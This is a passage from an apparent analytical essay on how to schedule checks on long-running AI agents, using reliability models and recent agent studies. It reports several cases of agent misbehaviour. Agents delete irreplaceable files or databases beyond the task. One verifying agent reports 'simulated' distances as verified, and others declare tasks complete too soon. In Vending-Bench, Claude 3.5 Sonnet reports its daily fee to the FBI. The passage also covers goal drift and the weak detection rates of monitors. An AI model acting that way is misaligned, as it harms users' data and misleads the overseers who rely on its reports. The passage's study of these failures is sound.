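The commercial models in the study, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old, but newer models also succeed less often on longer chains of tasks. In *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), pass rates across 19 models fell from 92.9% on single tasks to 74.4% on chains of 20, with the labelled difficulty of the tasks held fixed.

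### Why falling accuracy per step is not a rising hazard

Mittal also measured accuracy at each step. In long runs, accuracy averaged 0.58 in the first third and 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as a rising hazard, which would support checking more often late in the run.

But the hazard covers only runs that are still free of errors, whereas this average includes steps taken after an error. An agent that gets one account balance wrong may keep reporting wrong balances even if all its later arithmetic is correct. Suppose a 30-step run has a constant hazard of 3% per step, and every step after the first error counts as wrong. Accuracy then averages 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over the last ten, a larger fall than in the study, even though the hazard never rises.

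The timing of first errors doesn't support a rising hazard either. On average, the first error came about a third of the way through the run, which is what a constant hazard would produce if about 12% of runs had no error. If the hazard rose linearly from zero and the same share of runs had no error, the average first error would come just after the middle. The data mix weak and strong models, and the weak ones raise the share of early errors, so the hazard could still rise within individual runs.

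More steps at the same risk are a reason to make more checks in total, but not to move them towards the end.

### Longer input at the same difficulty

Asking the same kind of question with different amounts of text around it tests the effect of context length more directly. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tested whether models could tell if a statement followed from a set of rules and facts. The hardest questions needed a chain of 22 inferences and had about 62,000 tokens of input. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was right 67% of the time at 20 inferences. At 22 inferences, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing.

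In these questions, longer chains of inference always came with longer inputs, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues made a second set in which questions with chains of every length shared the same input. They tested four open models on both sets.

| Inferences needed | Tokens in original input | Accuracy with original input | Accuracy with shared input of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
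| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

When a question only required looking up a fact, the longer input lowered accuracy by 13.6 points. With the input length fixed, requiring ten inferences instead of a lookup lowered it by another 17.3 points. Input length and the number of inferences therefore had effects of similar size in this test. Accuracy on Zhao's chains of calculations also fell when the lists in the prompt were slightly longer.

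Models may perform worse late in a run partly because they reason less when the context is longer. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) compared the same mathematics problems with and without additional text. A few hundred tokens of distracting text shortened the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer prompts shortened it by up to 50%. Accuracy fell mostly on medium and hard problems, so a long context may do little harm to routine steps.

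The effect also varies between models. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026), models had to work out the rule behind a series of 100 to 1,000 rounds of interaction. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini were less accurate on longer series, even though these contained more evidence. Two DeepSeek models showed no significant change.

### Context length in long coding runs

*ProgramDistill* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on context length in current coding agents. The agent receives a web application with missing features and a working copy whose code it cannot see. It has to restore the missing features, which depend on each other. As their number rose from one to eight, the success rate fell from 100% to 64% for GPT-6 Astra and from 96% to 32% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

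Context length explains little of the decline in success as the number of missing features rises. Runs with more missing features did have longer contexts, with a median of 47,500 tokens per step for one feature and 107,500 for eight. But most of that growth came by the fourth feature, and success kept falling afterwards. Among runs that averaged 40,000 to 80,000 tokens per step, success fell from 82.6% with one feature to 24.2% with eight. When Kim and colleagues compared runs on the same task, those with longer contexts did slightly better, if anything.

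Multiplying the risk of failure on each feature doesn't fully explain the drop either. If Claude Opus 5 had a 96% chance of restoring each feature, it would restore all eight 72% of the time, more than twice its actual rate. One likely reason is that agents did less work on each feature when there were more of them. With eight times as many features, runs were only twice as long (251 steps instead of 124), and agents spent 8.5 steps per feature looking at the working copy, down from 34.6. Agents that do less work on each part of a large task need a check after every part, whether it comes early or late in the run.

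If a longer context does raise the hazard, checks should be more frequent when the context is longer, regardless of the step number. For example, if the harness replaces the record of the run with a short summary every 100 steps, the context is about as long at step 90 as at steps 190 and 290, and much shorter at step 210. Checks should then be most frequent just before each summary, and the last hundred steps need no more checks than the first hundred.

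### Errors already in the record

Language models learn to continue text, so a record full of mistakes may lead a model to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues call this self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025). They gave models a dictionary that mapped words to numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. This avoids the problem with Mittal's average, because an earlier mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the task went on.

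To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, smaller models were still less accurate than at the first turn, which shows an effect of context length. Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained almost perfect. As the share of errors rose, accuracy fell even in the largest models. The very large models therefore had a nearly constant hazard of a first error over the 100 turns, and their error rate rose because of earlier mistakes.

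These results are for models that answer without reasoning first. Qwen3 models that reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 however many of their earlier answers were wrong, even if all were. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for the right answer instead of the most likely continuation. They also suggest that the model may think about each turn afresh because the harness removes the reasoning from earlier turns.

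Today's leading agents all reason, so self-conditioning of this simple kind may matter less for them. But an agent on a real task needs its record to know what it has already done. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that a model's accuracy on clean input poorly predicted its accuracy when the context contained mistakes, so a capable model can still be vulnerable.

### Errors compared with neutral text

A failed action also makes the context longer, so a fair test of its effect has to compare it with other text of the same length. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, made this comparison with Qwen3-8B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They paused runs a quarter or half of the way through and added one to three turns to the record, either failed actions with their error messages or neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The simulated house and the number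 of remaining actions stayed the same.

| Turns added | Failed actions, at one quarter | Neutral turns, at one quarter | Failed actions, halfway | Neutral turns, halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −4.3 | −2.3 |
| 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −6.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −8.8 | −5.9 |

Failed actions lowered the success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than neutral turns did. When Wang and colleagues added three turns, about two thirds of the drop came from the additional text and one third from the errors in it. The harm was similar at both points in the run.

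In ordinary runs, the difference looked much larger. Qwen3-8B completed 40.1% of tasks when its record contained no failed actions and 6.7% when failed actions made up at least 40% of the record. Much of this gap probably comes from hard tasks, which cause both more failed actions and more failed runs. Treating the whole gap as the effect of errors in the record would greatly overestimate that effect.

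Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20 to 48% resembled self-conditioning, depending on the benchmark. These estimates are subjective, since it is often unclear whether an agent repeated a mistake because the mistake was already in its record or because the task was hard.

### Correcting the record and the work

The way a check handles an error it finds also affects the rest of the run. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 runs in which an agent had saved a wrong value. They measured recovery as the share of the next few values that the new agent got right. Those values usually included the one the first agent had gotten wrong.

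A truthful note that named the error and gave the correct value raised recovery to 66%, compared with 51% for a note without useful information. Pakhomov and colleagues also tested a version in which they edited the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, although the wrong one was still in place. Recovery fell from 50% to 44%, even though the correct value was now in the context. The record affected how often these models recovered, and a false record of success did more harm than a visible mistake.

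Deleting a failed attempt can also lead a model to repeat it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), small models repeated exactly the same failed tool call 2.6 times as often when the harness deleted the attempt before letting them retry. After a rollback, the repaired state may therefore need a short note about what went wrong.

If errors in the record cause later ones, the operator should try to catch the first error. By the time the error rate has risen, many runs already contain a mistake.

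### Harder steps and longer runs

Some steps are harder than others regardless of what comes before them. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) kept the context of its artificial tasks at 128,000 tokens and made the required operations harder. Accuracy fell sharply for models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Similarly, in the coding tasks of Kim and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 92.9% of tasks that left the user interface in place and 76.9% of those that also required rebuilding it.

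An agent's error rate will rise towards the end of a project if the hard part comes last, for example when the agent has to connect components it built separately. The operator should then check more often during that part. A database migration at the start of a project may also need frequent checks, with fewer afterwards.

A run can also be long because it is failing. *Coherence Collapse* (2026) examined 914 failed coding runs for a type of failure that includes aimless editing and damage to code that was almost right. This type accounted for 63.7% of failures in the longest quarter of runs and 21.7% in the shortest quarter. But aimless editing makes a run longer. When agents damaged nearly correct code, they did so later in longer runs, but greater length did not make the damage more likely. The error rate at step 200, measured across many runs, may therefore be high because most runs that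 get that far were already going badly.

### Drift from the goal

Recent models show little drift in controlled tests, although drift sounds like the clearest case of deterioration during a run. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market, while messages from others in the simulation pressed them to reduce emissions instead. The drift score was 0 if an agent invested only according to its instructions and 1 if it invested only in stocks that went against them. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while the newer models stayed at or near zero.

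Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further from the goal over the next ten steps. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. Some of the other models seemed to identify the right goal but did not act on it effectively.

In another experiment, the instructions set one goal for the first 16 or 32 steps and a different one afterwards. GPT-4o-mini completed the first phase and ten steps of the second, and then a newer model took over. The newer models drifted more after the 32-step phase than after the 16-step one. In the longer version, most of them invested new money according to the current goal but didn't sell the stocks they had inherited.

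Like the effect of earlier errors, drift in these tests depended mainly on what was already in the record and the portfolio, so checks should be timed accordingly. When one agent takes over from another, the operator should compare the work with the original instructions at the handover, even early in a run. The experiments provide little evidence about runs of several hundred steps, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so slow drift over longer runs is still possible.

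Agents can also drift from required formats. Mittal found that 21% of runs contained an output that the harness could not read as a valid action, and that the share was higher for longer tasks. The share would also rise with task length if the risk were the same at every step.

### Breakdowns that did not coincide with a full context

In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), agents ran a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. They ordered products, stocked the machine, set prices and paid a $2 daily fee. Each model's context held only the latest 30,000 tokens of its record, so it stopped growing once it reached that length.

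The growing context does not appear to have caused the breakdowns, because they did not consistently occur while it was growing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped making sales after 102 days on average, 51 days after its context had reached the limit. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped after 25 days, long before its context would have filled up. Across nine models, the correlation between the day sales stopped and the day the context filled up was only 0.167.

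Nine averages of five runs each are weak evidence, and a long context may still have made errors more likely. In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more room for their record did worse than agents with less. But the point at which the context filled up did not determine when an agent broke down. A constant hazard would also produce some late breakdowns, since some agents avoid trouble for a long time by chance.

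The usual trigger was a misunderstanding about a delivery. An agent assumed that its order had arrived on the morning of the expected date, when it would come later that day. It received an error message when it tried to stock the machine, and then began trying to fix a problem that did not exist. In one run of about 18 days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the daily fee to the FBI as a financial crime.

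A person checking the stock records after each failed attempt to fill the machine could have caught these misunderstandings. Such a check is as necessary for the first delivery as for the fiftieth. The models in the study are several generations old, so their breakdown rates can't be used to predict those of current agents.

### Ageing across sessions

An agent that remembers earlier conversations can also deteriorate over weeks or months of use. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated more than 400 histories of 50 to 200 sessions, using six models and ten memory systems, which carry information from one session to later ones. At intervals, they asked the agents factual questions and scored the answers against a key. Accuracy generally declined as the number of sessions grew.

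Zhu and colleagues distinguish four mechanisms:

- **Compression:** the system loses details when it summarises or rewrites its memory.
- **Interference:** similar facts accumulate and crowd out the one the agent needs.
- **Revision:** the agent uses an outdated value, or fails to work out something that depends on a series of changes.
- **Maintenance:** an operation on the system, such as replacing the model that manages the memory, removes facts the agent used to know.

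The decline of an agent's stored memory is closer to wear in a machine than anything that happens within a single run, because the memory lasts from one session to the next and changes with use. But its age is measured in sessions, so an agent in its 200th session may use an outdated fact at the first step, and checking more often near the end of that session would not help. Operators could instead test the memory with questions whose answers they know, more often as it ages and again after any change of model.

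The two kinds of deterioration overlap when an agent has to summarize its own record several times during a long run. Each summary may lose details that later ones cannot restore, so compression can affect a single run too.

### One rising error rate, three schedules

Suppose an operator records many 300-step runs without checks and finds that the error rate per step rises from 1% at the start to 4.8% at the end. The right schedule for checks depends on the cause of this rise. In each case below, unless stated otherwise, one check and one step taken after an undetected error count as equal losses.

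If progress through the run causes the rise in the error rate, the hazard itself increases from 1% to 4.8%. The square-root rule then shortens the interval between checks from about 14 steps at the start to 6.5 at the end.

Earlier errors could produce the same figures by making later errors more likely, even if the hazard of a first error stays constant. Suppose the chance of a first error is always 1% per step, but once a run contains an error, each later step has a 5% chance of another. By step 300, about 95% of unchecked runs contain an error, so the average error rate is 4.8%. A check that finds the error and leads to a full repair brings the rate back to 1%, so the checks should be evenly spaced. They should also be closer together than if errors were independent, because an undetected error makes further errors more likely. If each further error adds 20 steps of repair work, the expected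 loss from every step after the first error doubles from 1 step of work to 2, and the best interval between checks falls from 14 steps to 10 throughout the run.

If the last steps are simply harder, the operator should use the 6.5-step interval for the hard steps, wherever they occur. In a similar task that starts with the hard part, the operator would check most often at the beginning.

To tell these causes apart, the operator can first measure the error rate at each step only in runs that have had no errors so far. If that rate stays at 1%, earlier mistakes explain the rise in the overall rate. If it also rises, the operator can give the late steps to a fresh agent that starts from a correct state, as Zhao did with the chains of calculations. If the fresh agent has a lower error rate, the cause is probably how far the original agent was into its run, and if the rate is unchanged, the cause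 is probably the difficulty of the steps.

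## The delay between an error and its visible effect

The timing of checks depends on how quickly an error does harm, as well as on where errors are likely. If an agent picks the wrong file at step 20, a check at step 30 is too late if the agent emails the file to a customer at step 21, but early enough if it sends the email at step 250. The inspection model doesn't account for this difference because it assigns the same loss to every step between an error and its detection. Maintenance engineers have another model for faults that exist for a while before they cause a breakdown.

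### Defects, delays and failures

A. H. Christer introduced the delay-time model in 1976 for building maintenance, and *Delay Time Models of Industrial Inspection Maintenance Problems* (Christer and Waller, 1984) extended it to industrial plant. In the model, a defect becomes detectable at time u, for example when a bearing starts to vibrate, and causes a failure at time u + h, where h is the delay time. A check between u and u + h finds the defect in time for a repair to prevent the failure, but a check before u finds nothing. A failure in this model is obvious as soon as it happens, unlike the failure of the seized fire pump.

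The delay depends on both the machine and who is checking it. In *Delay Time Modelling*, Wenbin Wang gives the example of a car exhaust whose support bracket is rusting through. The driver gets almost no warning before the exhaust falls off, but a mechanic looking under the car could have found the rust weeks or months earlier.

### The share of defects that become failures

Suppose defects arise at a constant rate λ, checks are perfect and take place every T units of time, and delays have the probability density f(h). A defect with delay h causes a failure before the next check only if it arises more than h before that check. When h is shorter than T, this is true of defects that arise in the first T − h of the interval, which is a fraction (T − h)/T of them. When h is longer than T, a check always comes in time. Averaging over all delays gives the share of defects that become failures:

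b(T) = ∫ ((T − h)/T) × f(h) dh, with h running from 0 to T.

Each interval therefore has λ × T × b(T) failures on average. If delays are exponential with mean μ, the integral becomes

b(T) = 1 − (μ/T) × (1 − e^(−T/μ)).

If the delay between a defect and the resulting failure is exponentially distributed, 21% of defects become failures when the inspection interval T is half the mean delay μ, 37% when T equals μ, and 57% when T is twice μ. When T is much shorter than μ, the share is close to T/(2μ), so halving the interval roughly halves the number of failures.

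Imperfect checks raise these figures. Wang reports that almost none of the case studies using this model supported the assumption that inspections find every defect. If the interval is half the mean delay and each check finds 70% of the defects present, independently of earlier checks, 33% of defects become failures, compared with 21% when checks are perfect. If each check finds only 30%, the share is 59%. A long delay helps because it gives several checks a chance to find the same defect.

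### The best interval between checks

Let c1 be the cost of a check and K the extra cost of a failure compared with repairing the defect in time. Leaving out the repairs that every defect needs, the cost per unit of time is

C(T) = c1/T + λ × K × b(T).

With exponential delays, setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − (1 + T/μ) × e^(−T/μ) = c1/(λ × K × μ).

The left side is always below 1, so if the right side is 1 or more, no interval is worth the cost, because too many failures happen before a check could prevent them. When T is short compared with the mean delay, the best interval is close to √(2 × c1 × μ/(λ × K)). This is the square-root rule from the inspection model with c2 replaced by K/μ, which spreads the cost of the failure over the delay.

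If the mean delay rises fourfold, the inspection interval then doubles, which would cancel the effect of a fourfold rise in the error rate late in a run.

The table gives exact intervals for an agent when a check takes as much work as one step and a failure adds 20 steps more work than a timely repair.

| Mean delay | Errors arise in 1% of steps | Errors arise in 4% of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | no checks | every 4.8 steps |
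| 10 steps | every 16.8 steps | every 6.1 steps |
| 40 steps | every 24.4 steps | every 10.9 steps |

A rising error rate shortens the intervals between checks at every delay in the table. At a mean delay of 10 steps, the interval shrinks by more than half because the square-root approximation doesn't hold for the long interval at the lower rate. Longer delays allow longer intervals wherever checks are worthwhile.

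The best inspection interval also depends on how much the delays vary. If every error took exactly 20 steps to do damage, a check every 20 steps would prevent every failure at any error rate. In this model, a rising error rate calls for shorter intervals only because some errors do damage sooner than others.

Wang applies the model to two types of infusion pump that an English teaching hospital checked every six months. In the volumetric pumps, a defect took 57 days on average to cause a failure. A check cost £15, a timely repair £50 and a failure about £2,000. The best interval between checks was about 30 days. If defects arise evenly over time, 22% of them would cause a failure with checks every 30 days, compared with 70% with checks every six months. In the peristaltic pumps, the average delay was 108 days, a failure cost about £1,000, and the best interval was around 70 days. Hospital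 staff had to guess the cost of a failure, and Wang warns that a different guess would have changed the recommendation.

### Checks before a fixed deadline

An agent's work often only has to be right when the agent delivers it. Cerone (1990), in *Inspection Interval for Maximum Future Reliability Using the Delay Time Model*, studies the equivalent problem for a component that has to work at the start of a mission. The operator makes a fixed number of inspections at equal intervals, but can choose a different gap between the last inspection and the mission.

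If the time until a defect occurs and the delay before it has a visible effect are both exponentially distributed, the best schedule makes the last gap equal to the others. The inspection model also gives even spacing when the hazard is constant.

Cerone also considers defects that are equally likely to arise at any time in the first ten units, so their hazard rises steeply. The average delay is two units. With one inspection before a mission at time 8, the best inspection time is 4.9, which is closer to the mission than to the start. The component then has a 51.2% chance of working at time 8, compared with 50.7% if the inspection is exactly halfway and 39.6% if there is none. Nearly all of the benefit comes from inspecting at all. Timing matters more for a mission at time 12, by which time the original component is certain to have developed a defect. The chance of working is then 20.0% with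 the best inspection time and 17.6% with an inspection halfway.

### Errors and failures in an agent's run

For an agent, the defect is the original error, and the failure occurs when the error reaches the output or can no longer be undone. When the agent rebuilding gotree gets a rule of the file format wrong in the first hour, the failure comes about thirteen hours later, when the agent delivers the program. The delay-time model counts any adequate check in between as a success, whether it happens in the second hour or the fourteenth, because it prevents the delivery of a faulty program. The model leaves out the work the agent wastes before the check, which the inspection and rollback models measure.

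If errors do harm only at delivery, their delays all end at the same step. In a run of 300 steps, an error at step 20 has a delay of 280 steps and an error at step 290 has a delay of 10. A single reliable check just before delivery prevents all of these failures, whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant. The danger of delivering bad work therefore justifies a thorough final check, but it doesn't justify making earlier checks gradually more frequent.

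As with the rusting bracket, whether an error can be detected depends on the check. In the chains of calculations that Zhao gave to Qwen3-8B, many errors looked like slips in reading a list. Of 1,066 first wrong results, 68% could have come from using an entry one or two places away from the right one. But 38% could have come from an entry five or six places away, so some of the matches are coincidences. A program that repeats the calculation finds such an error at once, but a person skimming the results may never notice it, because the wrong result is a number between 0 and 9 like all the others.

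### Hidden errors in coding runs

*Failure as a Process*, a study of coding agents by Zhao and colleagues, provides the most detailed evidence on delays. It covers 1,184 failed runs and 610 successful ones. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and two people reviewed each failed run and settled the labels. The median step was 7 for the decisive error, about 12 for the point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery, and about 16 for the first visible sign of trouble.

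The median time left to recover after a decisive error was one step. About 61% of these errors left at least one step, 44% left three or more, and 20% left more than ten. Based on these figures, a perfect check every ten steps would catch between 29% and 47% of the errors in time, and even a perfect check after every step would catch only 61%.

When Zhao and colleagues describe recovery as impossible after that point, they mean only that the agent did not recover by itself. An operator who can restore an earlier state can still save the run, though the discarded steps must be redone. These percentages therefore make a weaker case for constant checking than they would if recovery were really impossible. For most coding work in an isolated folder, the true failure comes at delivery, much more than one step after the error.

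A check also has to recognise the error, and automated monitors often miss it. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the beginnings of 600 runs and predict whether each had already passed the point of no observed recovery. Its alarms were right 82% of the time, but it detected only 18.2% of the runs that had passed that point. Adding the task's main requirements to its instructions raised the detection rate to 28.8%. Between 3.7% and 8.7% of failures set off an alarm before the point of no observed recovery.

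The requirements helped most in detecting errors that look reasonable in isolation. Detection rose from 3% to 22% when the agent had ignored a stated requirement, and from 15% to 32% when it had acted on a false assumption. Giving an early check better information about the task may therefore prevent more failures than adding more checks of the same kind.

Visible signs of trouble do not guarantee a recovery. Such signs appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed runs. Before the point of no observed recovery, the agent responded to at least one sign in 92% of those successful runs and 37% of those failed runs.

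### Evidence that agents did not use

Wang and colleagues, who described the agent that renamed its own account, looked for the origin of the failure in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of failures (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, 2025). In those 88 runs, the median origin was 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the origin and the final symptom was 67% of the run, or 5.5 steps. A few gaps were much longer, up to 126 steps, which raised the average to 17.9.

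Most of the errors were detectable long before the end of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 32 of those the evidence was already there when the error occurred. Agents acted on the evidence in only 7 runs. In 19 others, they acknowledged it but continued as before. In one of these, a verifying agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported them as verified.

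An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically planned a new next action but kept the false belief behind the old plan. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule for when to stop, so the agent would have repeated the error after a restore.

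A language model, Claude, did all of the annotation, and Wang and colleagues have not measured its agreement with human annotators on the same questions. They did compare the error origins Claude marked with the decisive steps that people had marked in Who&When. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of the 88 runs. Claude's origin was earlier in 37 runs and later in 11. Some disagreement is natural, because people marked the step whose correction would have saved the run, which can come after the error first enters a plan. Each of the three human annotators was also unsure about 15 to 30% of their own labels.

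### Failures with no single turning point

The delay-time model assumes that each failure starts with one defect, which is often untrue of agents, according to *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The study examined 2,518 runs on software, terminal and scientific tasks, in which human annotators had marked the first mistake. About 43% of the failed runs had no single turning point, and the failure seemed to build up gradually. The share was 50% for software tasks, 43% for terminal tasks and 28% for scientific ones.

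In such a run, a check for a single wrong step may never find anything. Comparing overall progress with the goal might reveal the problem, but the study gives no estimate of how early.

In runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent failed the task 69.5% of the time and never noticed the mistake 38.5% of the time. The outcome depended heavily on feedback from the environment. After making a mistake, agents still solved 72% of software tasks, because error messages and tests helped them recover, but only 19% of terminal tasks. In about 84% of failed software and terminal runs, the last step looked correct, so an operator who inspects only the end of the record will miss most failures.

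The types of mistake also changed during a run. Rahman and colleagues had language models classify 6,967 mistakes and divided each run into thirds. Problems with tools and the environment, such as missing software, fell from 14% of mistakes in the first third to about 3% in the last. Mistakes in finishing the task, such as declaring it complete too soon, and in checking the work, such as testing the wrong thing, appeared only late. They made up about 6% and 4% of mistakes in the last third.

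Many of the late mistakes were consequences of earlier ones. On software tasks, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On terminal tasks, these rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. The share of mistakes that did not follow from an earlier one fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last. An average error rate per step would therefore overstate the risk of a new mistake late in a run.

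### What early origins show about the hazard

First errors in failed runs cluster early even when the hazard is constant, because a run that has already gone wrong cannot have its first error later. Error origins at 0.18 of the run, or at step 7 of 27, therefore don't by themselves show that the hazard is highest at the start.

Suppose a share q of all runs fail, every run has the same length and constant hazard, and the first error is always fatal. If H is the hazard accumulated over a whole run, then q = 1 − e^(−H). Half of the failures have begun by the point x at which 1 − e^(−Hx) = q/2. Solving for x gives the median position of the first error in failed runs:

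x = log(1 − q/2) / log(1 − q).

The table compares this with a hazard that rises in a straight line from zero.

| Share of runs that fail | Median first error, constant hazard | Median first error, rising hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 87% | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| 98% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

Under a constant hazard, a median of 0.18 would require about 98% of runs to fail. Zhang and colleagues kept only failed runs in Who&When, so the failure rate has to come from other studies of the same systems. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes both successful and failed runs. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team of agents for each task, failed in 85 of 147 runs (58%), and Magentic-One, which has a fixed team, failed in 91 of 149 (61%). *Magentic-One* (2024) reports the developers' own tests on GAIA and AssistantBench, the two question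 sets used in Who&When. The system's failure rate was 62% on GAIA. On AssistantBench, it gave exactly the right answer 13.3% of the time, a failure rate of about 87%.

At these rates, a constant hazard would put the median first error between 28% and 40% of the way through a run, later than the 18% that Wang and colleagues found. The coding runs are closer to the prediction. About 66% of them failed, and at that failure rate the formula puts the median error 37% of the way through. The median decisive error came at step 7 and the median run length was 27 steps, which puts the error roughly 26% of the way through.

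Differences between tasks could explain the remaining gap. Suppose half of the tasks fail 98% of the time and the other half 22% of the time, with a constant hazard in every run. The overall failure rate is 60%, but most failures come from the hard tasks, where errors occur early, so the median first error in failed runs is 20% of the way through. The same frailty effect makes a constant hazard look like a falling one in METR's data. Early first errors are therefore not evidence that agents become more reliable as they work.

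Early origins are evidence against a very steep rise in the hazard. If the hazard started at zero and rose linearly, the median origin would be 0.41 of the way through the run, even on tasks that fail 98% of the time. A moderate rise is harder to exclude, because on those tasks a hazard that doubled during the run would only move the median from 0.17, its value under a constant hazard, to 0.23.

### Runs in which the first mistake comes late

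Software runs in the study by Rahman and colleagues show the opposite pattern. On average, software runs with a mistake lasted 27.8 steps, and the first mistake came at step 17.8. If each run had a constant hazard, the average first mistake would come no later than the middle, at about step 14, even if tasks varied in difficulty. On terminal tasks, the first mistake came at step 12.4 of 34.8 on average, well within the first half.

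The annotators' definition of a mistake probably explains much of the difference. Only a decision that changed something could count, so an agent still reading files could hardly make a mistake. Software agents usually read the code before they edit it, so their opportunities for error begin later. A mistake may also affect how long the run lasts. If agents submit their work soon after a bad edit, the edit will always appear late in the run. In either case, the operator should start checking when the agent starts editing, whatever the step number.

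Chen and colleagues also found that the pattern depends on the system. Decisive errors were concentrated in the early steps of Magentic-One and of SWE-agent, a system for software tasks, but were spread across the run in Captain-Agent. They link the early errors to initial planning and to assigning tasks to components. Captain-Agent forms its teams during the run, so it can make such errors at many points.

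### The limits of samples made only of failures

These samples leave out successful runs, so they cannot be used to estimate the hazard at a step. The failure rates above partly compensate, but they come from different runs and sometimes different models.

Relative positions are also imprecise in short runs. Most of the Who&When runs in the study by Wang and colleagues came from Captain-Agent, whose runs had a median of 9 steps. In a 9-step run, moving the error's origin by one step changes its relative position by 0.11. In a fifth of the Captain-Agent failures, the error came before the work began, because the managing agent passed a garbled or different task to its team. Checking the task description once would have caught these errors, and they provide little information about how the hazard develops over hundreds of steps.

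Technical faults distort the sample further. Wang and colleagues found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of them, the harness then produced a final answer that no agent had written. These faults add failures and shorten runs, which changes both quantities in the test.

A failed run can also be long because the agent keeps working after its error. If an agent makes a fatal error at step 7 and continues to step 35 while trying to repair something, the error falls 20% of the way through the run. If the run had ended at step 20, as it normally would, the error would have fallen 35% of the way through. Most agents in the coding study continued like this, so their errors may look earlier than they would in runs of a planned length.

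### Early checks that save work

Whatever the hazard, an early error gives the agent more time to build on it. This makes it possible to estimate the value of one additional check in a run that always has a final check. Suppose all work after an error is wasted and both checks are perfect. The additional check at step s then saves

(chance of an undetected error at step s) × (steps left before the final check).

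As a run proceeds, it becomes more likely that an error has already occurred, but fewer steps remain before the final check would find it. In a 300-step run with a hazard of 0.1% per step, an additional check saves an average of 8 steps at step 30, 21 at step 150 and 7 at step 270.

If errors are rare and their rate is constant, the best place for the additional check is halfway through the run. If the rate rises linearly from zero, the best place is two thirds of the way through, or step 200 of 300. So even a steeply rising error rate is no reason to put this check close to the end.

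An early check is less valuable if it often misses early errors. Chen and colleagues tested whether a language model with tools for searching the record could identify the decisive step in failed runs. In Magentic-One runs, it found the step in 8% of cases when the step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last third. The model saw the complete run each time. A check made early in a run would have a much shorter record to search, but also less evidence, because the error's consequences would not have appeared yet.

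### Late checks that prevent damage

A check just before an irreversible action can be valuable even if few steps remain. Suppose the agent in the same 300-step run deletes the old version of a database at step 270, and a wrong deletion would do damage equivalent to 500 steps of work. By then, 24% of runs contain an error. If one error in four would make the deletion harmful, a check just before the deletion saves about 30 steps in prevented damage and 7 in rework. The total of about 37 steps is more than the 21 saved by the check at step 150. If the deletion came at step 30 instead, the agent would need the check just before that step.

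Some evidence suggests that destructive actions are a particular risk late in long runs. Rahman and colleagues searched the runs for unsafe actions and found 65, most of which deleted or overwrote files, data or databases. None was necessary for the task, and 75% were irreversible. Many occurred late, when the agent cleared files or freed resources to keep going. One agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, yet the run still counted as solved.

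These findings are less certain than those about first mistakes. The two language models used in the audit differed most on unsafe actions, and their estimates of the number of solved runs with irreversible destruction ranged from 3 to 14. The study does not report unsafe actions by position in the run, so it does not show how much the risk rises. More than half of the 65 actions were in steps that the annotators had labelled correct. A check that only tests whether each step advances the task could therefore miss them, however frequent the check is.

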